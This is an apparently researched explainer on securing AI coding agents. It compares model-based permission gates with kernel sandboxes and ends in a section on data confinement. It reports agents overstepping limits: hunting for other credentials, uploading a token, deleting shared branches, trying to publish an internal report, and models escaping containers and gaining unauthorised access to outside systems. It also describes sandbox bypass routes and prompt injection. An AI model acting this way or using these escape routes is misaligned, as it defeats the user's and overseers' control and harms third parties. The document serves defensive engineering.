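# Model-based permission gates and kernel-level sandboxes: what each can and cannot guarantee

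## What are a permission gate and a sandbox, and why do AI agents need them?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a computer through tools such as a shell (the program that takes typed commands), a file editor and a web client. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are prominent examples. An agent asked to repair a program reads files, runs commands, changes code and contacts other machines, often for a long time without anyone watching. Permission gates and sandboxes can limit the damage if it runs a harmful command. A permission gate checks a proposed action before it runs and allows or blocks it. In the gates discussed here, a second language model makes that decision. A kernel-level sandbox is a set of limits on files, network and other resources that the operating system enforces on a running program and every program it starts.

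Permission gates and sandboxes are easy to confuse because both prevent some actions, but they differ in what can be guaranteed about them in advance. A guarantee, in the strict sense, is a claim that holds for every program and every input, as long as stated conditions are met. Whether a gate or a sandbox can provide such a guarantee depends on where it operates in the agent's work cycle.

### How an agent acts on a computer

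*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, and Claude Code works the same way in outline. A program on the user's machine, the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools in a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, for example to run `ls`, which lists the files in a directory. The harness runs each requested tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message. One request from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

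Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical run in which the user asks the agent, in one sentence, to fix failing tests. The agent then chooses its own steps. It might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

The model only produces text. Nothing on the disk changes until the harness acts on that text, so a check can run between the request and its execution. The harness also adds tool output to the same prompt that holds the user's instructions, whether that output is an error log, a web page or a file written by a stranger.

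What the harness can do with a request depends on the operating system. A process is a running program, with its own memory and a set of rights. The kernel is the core part of the operating system that controls the disk, memory and network hardware. A process makes a system call to ask the kernel for something it cannot do alone, such as opening a file or a network connection. When the harness starts a shell and the shell starts a compiler, each new process normally carries the identity of the user who launched the harness, and the kernel checks system calls against that user's rights. The kernel has no separate category for commands generated by a model. Anthropic says that if the user can do something from the command line, so can Claude. On a developer's laptop, that may include reading private keys, publishing code under the company's name and changing a live database.

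### Why an agent may take a dangerous action

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager action is meant to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's internal incident log describes an agent that hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens that might work. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a production database. Such actions are hard to catch because they involve no hostile reasoning and look like ordinary problem-solving taken one step too far. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which describes OpenAI's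 gate for Codex, offers a plausible explanation. The main agent is trained to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about a fact, usually about what an action will affect. It may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. In practice, such mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent was guessing which job the user meant, and it also acted on that guess without the user's authorization.

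In a prompt injection, an outside attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a file, and the instructions redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. This is possible because the agent loop puts the planted text and the user's request in the same prompt, and the model has to infer which has authority.

Finally, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it evaluated every model for it before release. That is one developer's observation about its own models at one date, so a defence meant to last should not rely on it.

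The four causes call for different changes to the model's training or instructions. The cause matters less for a control outside the model, because Anthropic's answer to all four is to block the action. But these causes only explain why an agent proposes something dangerous. An agent can also propose an ordinary action that starts a program, which then does harm on its own.

### Why asking the user wore out

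The obvious way to control an agent is to have it ask the user before acting. In manual mode, Claude Code waits for the user's approval before editing files or running shell commands. By default, Codex lets the agent read files, and lets it edit files and run local commands within a designated folder, but asks before going beyond that. Users can still face many requests. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues count 720 that would have interrupted the user under manual approval, many of them mundane network requests or simple scripts.

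In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve.

How much do those percentages show? Less than it seems, and two standard measures make clear why. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the fraction of dangerous actions that a reviewer allows. The false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless actions that a reviewer blocks:

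- miss rate = dangerous actions allowed ÷ all dangerous actions
- false-positive rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions

Miss rates and false-positive rates apply to human reviewers as well as models. Suppose 10 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous. A reviewer with both rates at zero refuses those 10 and approves the other 990, or 99%. A reviewer who approves everything without reading has a miss rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero, and approves 100%. The two approval rates differ by only one point, although the second reviewer misses every dangerous action. A reported approval rate of 97% is lower than both, but it doesn't show whether the refused prompts were the dangerous ones. OpenAI's automatic reviewer also approves around 99% of what it sees.

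Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is weak evidence that people push back when they engage with a question, because a plan offers far more to disagree with than a single command, and sending a plan back is a normal part of working on it.

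Both products let a user write an allow rule, which approves in advance every command of a certain form. A rule for one test command is fairly harmless, but a rule for every command that begins with `python` allows nearly anything. Python is a general programming language, so the agent can write a script that deletes files, reads keys or contacts a server.

Such rules are common. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand, a share that was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice also allow any command. Its wording leaves some doubt about whether these two figures refer to all active users or only to those with a rule. About 62% of users had at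 some point turned on the mode that skips permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

Anthropic published these numbers while it was making its own gate the default, so it had an interest in making manual review look bad. But OpenAI's account describes the same habits. Trębacz and colleagues found that users switched to Full Access, a mode in which the local environment enforces no limits, or approved commands whose consequences they did not understand. A "sizable minority" in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file pre-approved a command that launches another Codex session with its protections off.

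Fatigue may not explain all of this. According to The Decoder's report on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Some may have learned that the agent does routine work well. But whether users stop checking out of well-founded trust or fatigue, nobody is looking for the rare command that should be refused. Prompting was meant to be the safe option, but for many users it provides no check. Consistent with this, most paid testers in a controlled experiment by Anthropic approved a dangerous command placed among routine ones.

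### Two replacements for the prompt

Anthropic divides the alternatives into supervising what an agent does and limiting what it is able to do. A permission gate is a form of supervision in which a second model, rather than the user, decides whether an action should run. Claude Code's gate is auto mode, which Anthropic has made the built-in default for terminal and VS Code sessions. Codex's gate, Auto-review, handles escalations, which are requests to run one action outside the sandbox. The two differ in coverage, the share of an agent's actions that a boundary examines. Auto-review does not examine actions inside the sandbox, while auto mode reviews most shell commands but not file reads or ordinary edits within the project. A model can take the user's request into account, which is useful because the same command can be routine in one conversation and disastrous in another. Like the person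 it replaces, the model has a miss rate and a false-positive rate, and lowering one tends to raise the other.

A sandbox limits what a command can do. Someone decides beforehand which files the command may read or change and which network addresses it may reach, and the operating system enforces those limits on the running process and every process it starts. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* contrasts this with permission decisions, which Claude Code makes before a command runs, based on the command's text. The sandbox applies while the command runs, regardless of why the model chose it. Work inside the limits needs no approval, so users see fewer prompts; Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer in the company's internal use. OpenAI's *Sandbox* also presents its sandbox as a remedy for approval fatigue. However, a sandbox needs upkeep, because each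 new capability must be configured and a task that requires access to the network or the wider machine may need an opening in the boundary. Limits that are too tight break legitimate work and lead users to switch the sandbox off.

### Three test actions

Three concrete actions, all starting from a legitimate request, give the comparison something to work on.

**Action A: the install script.** In this constructed example, an agent needs a software library and runs the usual command to install it. The package contains an install script, which the package manager runs automatically on the user's machine, and the script tries to write to the user's SSH configuration. SSH is the standard program for logging in to remote computers, and its files hold keys and settings that control who may log in where. Changing them can give an outsider lasting access. The agent proposed a command that developers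 run every day, but the attempted write comes from code that the agent and the user may not have read.

**Action B: the branches.** A user tells the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in git, the program most developers use to track versions. Some exist only on the user's machine, others on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the branches on the server, builds a pattern that matches many of them and issues a command to delete those branches. Anthropic took the example from its incident log and notes that the user may have meant only the local ones. No outsider is involved, and the agent uses the user's own valid access to the server. The only doubt is which branches the instruction covered.

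In **Action C**, an agent tries to upload an internal report to a company drive. When the upload fails, it sets out to post the report to a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic describes this as an incident from its internal use of Claude Code. The user wanted the report uploaded but not made public, and deleting the post would not remove any copies outsiders had already made.

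## How does the operating system enforce a sandbox?

The kernel can enforce a sandbox because a program needs the kernel to do nearly anything outside its own memory. The idea goes back to at least 1972, when James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force considered how one computer could serve users with different security clearances when some of them might write hostile programs. Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks each attempt by a program to use a file, device or other resource against a record of what that program may do. He required that the check run on every attempt, that no program be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

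A check at the system-call interface can meet the first two requirements. The processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, in which they cannot operate the disk or the network card directly or change the kernel's memory. To write a file, a program has to make a system call, which switches the processor to the kernel's code. A check there runs on every such call, whatever language the program uses and whoever wrote it.

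A check on system calls also has far fewer cases to cover than a check on the text of a command. An agent can delete a file with `rm`, a Python script or a program it has just compiled, but all three use one of the same few system calls. A sandbox therefore limits a Python script as tightly as any other program.

Mainstream kernels do not meet Anderson's third requirement. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, too many for anyone to verify completely, so a sandbox built on it depends on the kernel having no exploitable error.

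### How the kernel stops the install script

In Action A, an agent installs a library whose install script tries to write to the user's SSH configuration. Suppose a sandbox lets commands write only inside the project folder and contact only the package registry, the server that distributes the library.

1. The agent requests the install command. The harness sets the limits and starts the command inside them.
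2. The package manager downloads the library from the registry and unpacks it in the project folder. The sandbox permits both.
3. The package manager starts the install script as a new process, and the kernel applies the parent's limits to it.
4. The script makes a system call to open the SSH configuration file for writing.
5. The kernel works out which file the path refers to, finds that the policy does not allow writing there, and returns an error instead of an open file. On Linux the message typically reads "Read-only file system", and on macOS "Operation not permitted".

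The script may stop at the error or continue, but the SSH configuration is unchanged. Nobody has read the script, and the kernel's decision depended only on the process, the file and the operation, so disguising the script's code would make no difference. The kernel also cannot distinguish a malicious write from a useful one, so an installer that tries to save a harmless preference in the home directory fails in the same way.

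The inheritance in the third step is essential because a command could otherwise escape the limits by starting another program, which developer tools do constantly. OpenAI lists git, package managers and test runners among the tools that inherit these limits in Codex.

### The mechanisms on Linux and macOS

Linux has no single sandbox switch. Codex and Claude Code combine several kernel features, each of which restricts something different.

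A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that processes normally share, such as the file tree or the set of network interfaces. Bubblewrap, a small open-source program, creates namespaces and starts a command inside them. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a shortened form of the command Codex uses: `bwrap --ro-bind / / --bind $CWD $CWD`. The first option makes the whole file system read-only inside the namespace, and the second makes the current folder writable again. The user's files keep their normal permissions. Only processes inside the namespace get the restricted view, so the install script fails to write to a file that the user could edit in another window.

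Landlock adds access rules without changing a process's view of the filesystem. A process gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations allowed in each, and the kernel applies the list to that process and its descendants. These processes can add restrictions but cannot remove existing ones. Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that Codex used Landlock to restrict file access on Linux. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex relied mainly on bubblewrap and kept Landlock as a fallback, for instance inside containers that restrict the use of namespaces.

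Seccomp filters system calls. Before carrying out a call, the kernel runs a small program that receives the call's number and raw arguments. This filter can refuse a whole type of call, such as the one that creates a network socket. But calls pass file paths as pointers, which the filter cannot follow, so it cannot allow writing to one file and forbid writing to another. Seccomp therefore complements bubblewrap and Landlock.

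Willison describes Codex using seccomp to block network calls. In Claude Code's sandbox, the seccomp filter is optional and blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Without this block, a sandboxed process could use a socket to have a program outside the sandbox act for it, and the kernel would check that program's permissions instead. Anthropic warns that access to the socket of Docker, a widely used container manager, effectively gives access to the whole machine.

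On macOS, a single system, Seatbelt, controls access to both files and network connections. The harness writes a policy in Seatbelt's language and passes it to a built-in program, `sandbox-exec`, which starts the command under that policy. Vaughan's simplified example for Codex begins by denying everything, then allows all reads and allows writes in selected places. Seatbelt therefore refuses any operation the policy doesn't mention. Because the harness generates the policy as text when it starts a command, it can set different limits for each command without changing any file's permissions.

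### How a sandbox controls the network

A sandbox that limits only file access or only network access gives little protection. Anthropic argues that an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's SSH keys if it had unrestricted network access, or escape the sandbox and gain network access if it could change files without restriction.

The simplest limit is to block all network access, but then the agent cannot install a library. Claude Code's sandbox instead blocks direct connections and lets a command reach the network only through a proxy, a program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox to make connections on the command's behalf. On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace that has no connection to the user's network. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. The proxy checks the requested hostname against lists of allowed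 and denied domains, then connects or refuses.

Programs inside the sandbox need the proxy's address, which Claude Code provides through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. These are named settings that a process receives when it starts. Common tools such as `curl` and `npm` read them. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers do not, and Anthropic says that they cannot connect even to an allowed host. The limit doesn't depend on the variables, because a program that ignores them has no other way to reach the network.

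The kernel guarantees only that traffic must pass through the proxy. The proxy is an ordinary program that allows or blocks traffic by domain. By default, it relies on the hostname the client supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Filtering by domain is also coarse. In Action C, the proxy would block the post to the public code-sharing site if that site were not on the list of allowed domains, but many developers have to allow such a site because their own code is there.

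A proxy can apply narrower rules if it can parse the traffic. In the cloud version of Claude Code, git traffic goes through a proxy that checks, for example, that the agent pushes only to the configured branch. Anthropic does not discuss Action B, but a proxy that enforced this rule should block the deletion of any other branch on the server. The real GitHub credentials stay outside the sandbox, and the proxy attaches them after checking the request. Similarly, an optional feature of the local sandbox gives commands a placeholder instead of a secret token, and the proxy substitutes the real token only in requests to chosen hosts.

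### Why OpenAI built its Windows sandbox twice

On Windows, OpenAI ran into the practical difference between a setting that programs usually follow and a limit that the operating system enforces. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that when he joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or give Codex full access.

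Windows already had several forms of isolation, and Wiesen's team rejected three of them:

- AppContainer suits an application that can declare in advance what it needs, whereas a coding agent may run any developer tool.
- Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, isolates programs more strongly, but it is separate from the user's real files and tools, and Home editions of Windows lack it.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted processes from changing more trusted files. However, marking the project folder as low-trust would have opened it to every low-trust process on the machine.

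The first working version limited file writes with access-control lists and restricted tokens. On Windows, an access-control list specifies which identities may use a file and how. An identity can be a user, a group or a login session, and each process carries a token that lists its identities. OpenAI created an artificial identity, `sandbox-write`, that belonged to no user, and gave it permission to write in the project folder. Codex then started commands with a write-restricted token. Under such a token, Windows allows a write only if the user has permission and at least one identity on the token's restricted list also has permission. That list included `sandbox-write`.

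In Action A, the first check would pass because users may change their own SSH configuration. The second would normally fail because nothing on the restricted list has permission to write there. But the list also includes the built-in group Everyone, so the sandbox does not block writes to folders that anyone may write to. OpenAI's *Windows* guide explains that Codex may warn users about such folders.

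Network access was harder to restrict because OpenAI wanted the sandbox to work without administrator rights, which are generally needed to set up Windows Firewall rules. The first version relied on environment settings instead. It pointed the proxy variables at a dead address, set git's SSH command to fail immediately, and placed dummy versions of `ssh` and `scp` where the shell would find them before the real ones. This stopped much of the traffic from ordinary tools, but Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". Any program with its own networking code, even a harmless one, could connect without using those settings.

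Claude Code's Linux sandbox also sets proxy variables, but a program that ignores them has no network access. The weakness in the first Windows version was that such a program could still use the user's normal connection. A limit is enforced only if it holds even for programs that don't cooperate. The environment settings failed Anderson's first two requirements because a program could connect without consulting them and could change its own copy.

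OpenAI therefore gave up on a setup without administrator rights and turned to the firewall. But Windows cannot apply a firewall rule to an artificial identity on a token's restricted list. A rule against the real user would have cut off that person's other programs, and a rule against `python.exe` would have blocked Python everywhere. The second version solves this by running commands as a separate Windows user. Setup creates two such users, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and firewall rules block all outbound traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline`. A script started by an offline command runs as the same user, so the rules cover it as well.

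The separate users could not read the real user's profile folder, so setup has to grant them read access to it and to other common folders. Codex also needed an extra helper program because the main program could not reliably start restricted commands as another user.

According to OpenAI, Codex still falls back to the first version when it cannot complete the stronger setup, for example because company policy forbids new local users or firewall changes. A tightly managed work laptop can therefore end up with the weaker network protection.

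Windows may soon enforce more of the sandbox itself. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, in which a developer states which files and network domains an agent's code may use and Windows enforces those limits. OpenAI is a partner, and Navigara's third-party list of code changes indicates that Codex began accepting the containers as an option around August 2026.

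### What Codex and Claude Code restrict by default

These mechanisms protect an ordinary user only when the sandbox is on. The table compares the local versions, using OpenAI's documentation from May to July 2026 and Anthropic's from October 2026.

| Setting | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | On | Off; the user or an administrator turns it on |
| Where commands may write | Project folder and temporary folders | Project folder, folders the user has added and a temporary folder |
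| What commands may read | Nearly all files | Nearly all files, including stored credentials |
| Network | Off | No domains allowed at first; each new one needs approval |
| If the sandbox cannot work as configured | Refuses commands under a policy it cannot enforce | Runs commands without a sandbox if it cannot start |
| Windows without a Linux subsystem | Own sandbox, in a stronger and a weaker version | No sandbox |

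The Claude Code column describes the sandbox when it is on, except in the first row and the last two. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and some helper programs run with the user's full access.

Both products protect certain files inside the writable project folder. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex makes the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only. Since git records each commit in `.git`, even an ordinary commit has to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox permits commits but blocks changes to git's configuration and to hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. It also protects Claude Code's own settings so that, as Anthropic puts it, a sandboxed command "cannot modify its own policy". Without that protection,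 a command could loosen the limits for the next one.

When a user loosens the default network restrictions, Claude Code allows one approved domain at a time. Codex has a similar domain proxy, but it is off by default, and turning on network access without the proxy gives commands an unrestricted connection.

An administrator can make Claude Code stricter. One setting turns the sandbox on, another makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox cannot start, and a third stops the agent from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. Without the third setting, the agent may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox if the user, a rule or a model approves it.

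With either product at its default settings, the install script in Action A could still reach the SSH configuration. Codex would block the download because network access is off, but the agent might then ask to run the whole install command outside the sandbox. If the user agreed, the script would run with the user's full rights. In Claude Code, the sandbox would be off, so the script would run with those same rights once auto mode allowed the install command.

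## What does a sandbox guarantee, and where does the guarantee end?

Suppose the sandbox is on, it has started properly, and nobody approves a command outside it. Its guarantee about writing files is then as follows. For every program and every input, no process in the sandboxed process tree can write outside the permitted set of files, provided that:

1. the kernel is correct;
2. the policy permits only what its author meant to permit; and
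3. every route to the files passes through the kernel's check.

The process tree is the command that the harness starts, plus everything that command starts in turn.

The guarantee covers every program, including any that a brilliant and determined attacker would write, so it requires no assumptions about the agent's intentions or intelligence. The kernel checks the agent's system calls against the same policy, whatever led the agent to attempt a forbidden write. Intelligence matters only because a more capable agent is more likely to find where the guarantee's conditions fail, whether through an error in the kernel, a mistake in the policy or a route that nobody checks. We can't be certain that those conditions hold, and in that sense a sandbox, too, protects only with some probability.

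The guarantee covers only where an agent can change files. An agent can delete every file in the project folder without violating it, because the folder is in the permitted set. Limits on reading files and using the network must be stated separately, each with its own conditions.

### The code that has to be correct

The trusted computing base is all the code and configuration that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. For Claude Code's file limits on Linux, it includes the kernel, bubblewrap, the user's settings and the part of Claude Code that turns those settings into bubblewrap options. The network limits also depend on the proxy. The language model is not in the trusted computing base, which is the main attraction of a sandbox.

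*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a macOS research prototype that runs the agent in a kernel sandbox and sends all the agent's requests through a separate program, the broker. Its list of what must be trusted is unusually explicit: the kernel and its sandbox, the broker and its configuration, the person who writes the policy, and the person who answers approval requests. The broker has about 3,200 lines of code, excluding libraries, so one person could read all of it, which nobody could do for the kernel.

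A kernel flaw is dangerous because the sandboxed program makes its system calls to the same kernel that enforces the limits. If one of those calls triggers an exploitable flaw, the program may gain the kernel's powers and escape those limits. Stronger forms of isolation reduce a program's contact with the host's kernel.

| Form of isolation | What answers the program's system calls | What must fail before the program controls the host |
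|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel: ordinary containers, bubblewrap, Seatbelt | The host's kernel | The host's kernel |
| User-space kernel: gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The substitute, and then the host's kernel, which the substitute calls in fewer ways |
| Virtual machine: Kata Containers, Firecracker | A separate guest kernel | The virtual machine monitor or the hardware's separation |

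A container is a package of programs with its own view of the file system and network. According to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a single kernel vulnerability is enough to escape an ordinary container. gVisor slows programs that make many system calls. Firecracker runs microVMs, which are virtual machines with few simulated devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker because it starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. Anthropic runs its cloud sessions in virtual machines and recommends them to customers whose security policy requires a separate kernel.

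It is less clear whether microVMs are stronger than Seatbelt. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for macOS, accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but treats the comparison with Seatbelt as an open research question. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but enforces a detailed policy inside it, so which is stronger depends on the attacks one expects and on how each is configured. For example, a virtual machine with the user's whole home folder attached as a writable disk protects the SSH configuration less than a tight Seatbelt policy does.

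*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models could escape from containers in which the researchers had deliberately placed known weaknesses, and that Claude Mythos Preview later solved every task. These containers were badly configured or unpatched, and nobody was monitoring them, so the result does not show how often a well-maintained container would fail. The study did not cover escapes from virtual machines. The paper nevertheless advises developers to treat plain container isolation as insufficient, and cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it.

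Patching removes known flaws but not undiscovered ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had left an isolated test environment in July through a previously unknown vulnerability. So if an agent can discover new flaws, keeping the system fully updated does not prove that the first condition holds.

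Formal verification offers better evidence. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to a few functions such as memory protection and passing messages between programs, with roughly 10,000 lines of code. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires, for every input. Later proofs showed that, under this specification, a program in a suitably configured system cannot change data it has no right to change.

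These proofs also assume that the processor behaves as its model predicts and that some startup and low-level code is correct, and they do not rule out timing leaks. seL4 leaves file systems and network drivers to ordinary programs, whose correctness has to be shown separately. Verification therefore lets developers trust a short list of assumptions instead of a very large body of code, but it doesn't help those whose agents run directly on Linux, macOS or Windows.

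### Whether the policy matches what its author meant

The kernel enforces the policy it is given, even if that policy is not the intended one. In July 2026, Anthropic found that a misconfiguration had left supposedly sealed test environments connected to the internet, and that Claude models had then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. No barrier blocked the connection, so the models did not break through one. The prompt included a statement that Claude had no internet access, but such a statement does not restrict what a process can do.

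Nobody noticed the open connection until the review, although the earliest incidents dated from April. An overly loose policy typically goes unnoticed because every command still works, whereas an overly tight one makes a command fail and somebody investigates. A test that only checks whether the agent can do its job will therefore miss limits that are too loose, which are the more dangerous error. Someone also has to try the forbidden operations and confirm that they fail.

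How likely such an error is depends partly on what the software does when it cannot apply the policy. If Claude Code's shell sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and continues without it, so a user who misses the warning may believe the limits are in force. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which can wrap the whole Claude Code process, is stricter. If its settings file is invalid, it refuses to start. If there is no settings file, it starts with the network blocked and writing confined to a few folders. Anthropic still warns users that a clean start does not prove their settings have loaded.

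Even when an administrator makes Claude Code's sandbox compulsory, its lists of exceptions combine entries from the administrator, the user and the project. One of these lists names commands that run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has no setting to stop developers from adding to it. An administrator therefore can't guarantee that every command a developer uses will run inside the sandbox.

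A policy that was right when written can also become too broad later. When a user approves a new domain in Claude Code, the domain joins the allowed list and stays reachable after the download that needed it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this problem with PORTICO, a monitor that withdraws a permission when the subtask that justified it ends. In a controlled comparison, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse an expired permission, while an otherwise similar system without withdrawal allowed all 10. This result follows almost directly from the design. It confirms that the mechanism works, but doesn't show that stale permissions often cause harm.

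Santos-Grueiro distinguishes two relations when stating PORTICO's guarantee. The first describes which permissions the task justifies at a given moment. The second is an approximation that a computer can check, compiled from a written description of the task. PORTICO guarantees only the second, and how closely it matches the first depends on how well somebody wrote the description. An ordinary sandbox policy has the same limit. It can name files and network addresses, but a list of these rarely captures the user's purpose.

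### Routes that the check does not cover

Even with a correct kernel and a well-written policy, a sandbox protects only against operations that the policy applies to. Claude Code's shell sandbox does not cover the built-in file tools, hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) or MCP servers (helper programs that give the agent extra tools). Anthropic therefore considers the shell sandbox on its own insufficient for fully unattended work. Running the entire Claude Code process either in the sandbox runtime, in a container or in a virtual machine sandboxes these components too.

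A related gap arises when each tool has its own access rules. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and found that access checks sat in individual tools, so a refusal by one tool did not apply to the others. A limit on the process would avoid this gap because it would apply to a file operation whichever tool requested it.

A sandbox also controls the agent's processes only while they run, but a coding agent usually writes files that somebody will run later. When the user starts the finished program in another window, that program has the user's full rights. The same applies to settings files that an editor, git or Claude Code reads at its next start. Commey reports that most escapes in one published series of seven happened without breaking the sandbox, because the agent wrote a file in the permitted folder and a tool outside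 the sandbox later executed it. The guarantee formally held, since no sandboxed process wrote outside the permitted set.

Both Codex and Claude Code protect some files of this type, but a complete list is hard to write because developer tools keep adding new places to load code from. Protection also depends on when the system applies the list. Anthropic's sandbox runtime checks its protected names on every write on macOS, but on Linux it builds the list at launch, and its built-in protection does not cover files that the session creates later. Anthropic advises users to review writable folders after an unattended run.

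Path names cause trouble for a different reason: the operating system has to look up which file a path refers to. A symbolic link is a small file that redirects the lookup, so a path that appears to be in the project folder may lead somewhere else. The result of the lookup may also change over time. If a program checks a path, and another process changes a link in that path before the program opens the file, the program can write to a different file from the one it checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

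A kernel-level sandbox is less prone to this error than a check in the harness, because the kernel applies its rule to the file it is about to open. A harness that reads the text of a command has to predict which file that will be. Commey's broker avoids this mismatch by identifying the object a request refers to, basing its decision on that object, and confirming at the moment of use that it has reached the same one.

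Commey tried 74 attacks on several configurations. A list of allowed tools combined with a typical command sandbox failed to stop 56 of them. The broker failed to stop 2 and held another 14 for a human reviewer. Commey chose attacks that exercise these gaps, so the 56 failures do not measure how often a sandbox fails in ordinary use. The broker also interfered with some legitimate work, completing 43 of 46 harmless operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. While building and testing the prototype, Commey found eight flaws in it, seven of which were mismatches between a name and an object, the error the prototype was meant to prevent.

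Network access may be checked by a filter rather than the kernel, and the guarantee then holds only if the filter covers every way out. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had gotten past a network filter. OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May, before the company understood what it meant for containment. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In its report on that attack, OpenAI concluded that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should be independent. If the filter and the monitoring rely on the same faulty assumption, both may fail at once.

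### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Even when all three conditions hold, a sandbox cannot enforce some policies. Schneider (2000) worked out which ones in *Enforceable Security Policies*. He considered mechanisms that monitor a running program and stop it when its next step would violate the policy, such as security kernels, reference monitors and firewalls.

Schneider represents one run of a program as a sequence of steps, and the program as the set of all its possible runs. A security policy is any test that such a set either passes or fails. A monitor, however, sees only one run, and only its past. The policies it can enforce must therefore have three features:

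- The policy judges each run separately. A program complies exactly when every one of its runs passes some test P.
- If an unfinished run fails P, every continuation of that run fails as well. The monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
- If a run fails P, it does so after a finite number of steps, so there is a definite point at which to stop it.

A safety property is a requirement that some specified bad thing never happens. Access control rules, such as "No process writes outside the project folder," are safety properties because a run violates them as soon as it attempts a forbidden operation. Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce all of them, because it must also be able to prevent the bad thing. For example, a monitor cannot enforce a deadline in seconds because it cannot stop time from passing.

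Kernel sandboxes usually refuse an operation and let the program continue, as the kernel did with the install script in Action A. Schneider's monitors stop the whole program, but he notes that letting them return an error instead would not change which policies they can enforce. His analysis also explains why file limits and network limits combine well. Monitors operating together enforce all their policies, because a run continues only if every monitor allows it.

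No execution monitor can exactly enforce the information-flow rule that a program must not reveal a secret. Whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have done in runs that did not take place, which a monitor cannot observe. Suppose a program reads a secret and then sends the message "ready". The message leaks information if the program would have sent "waiting" for a different secret, but not if it sends "ready" whatever the secret is.

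A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the one its author wanted. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every send in the second. This stops the program from leaking what it read, but it also blocks a great deal of harmless work. A coding agent under this rule could not download a library after opening the project's source code. The monitor must still recognise every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

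### Why leaks are harder to prevent than writes

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) showed that a program can leak data in many ways. In Lampson's example, a customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. Access control alone cannot solve this problem, because the program needs the data to do its job. Lampson grouped the possible leaks under three headings.

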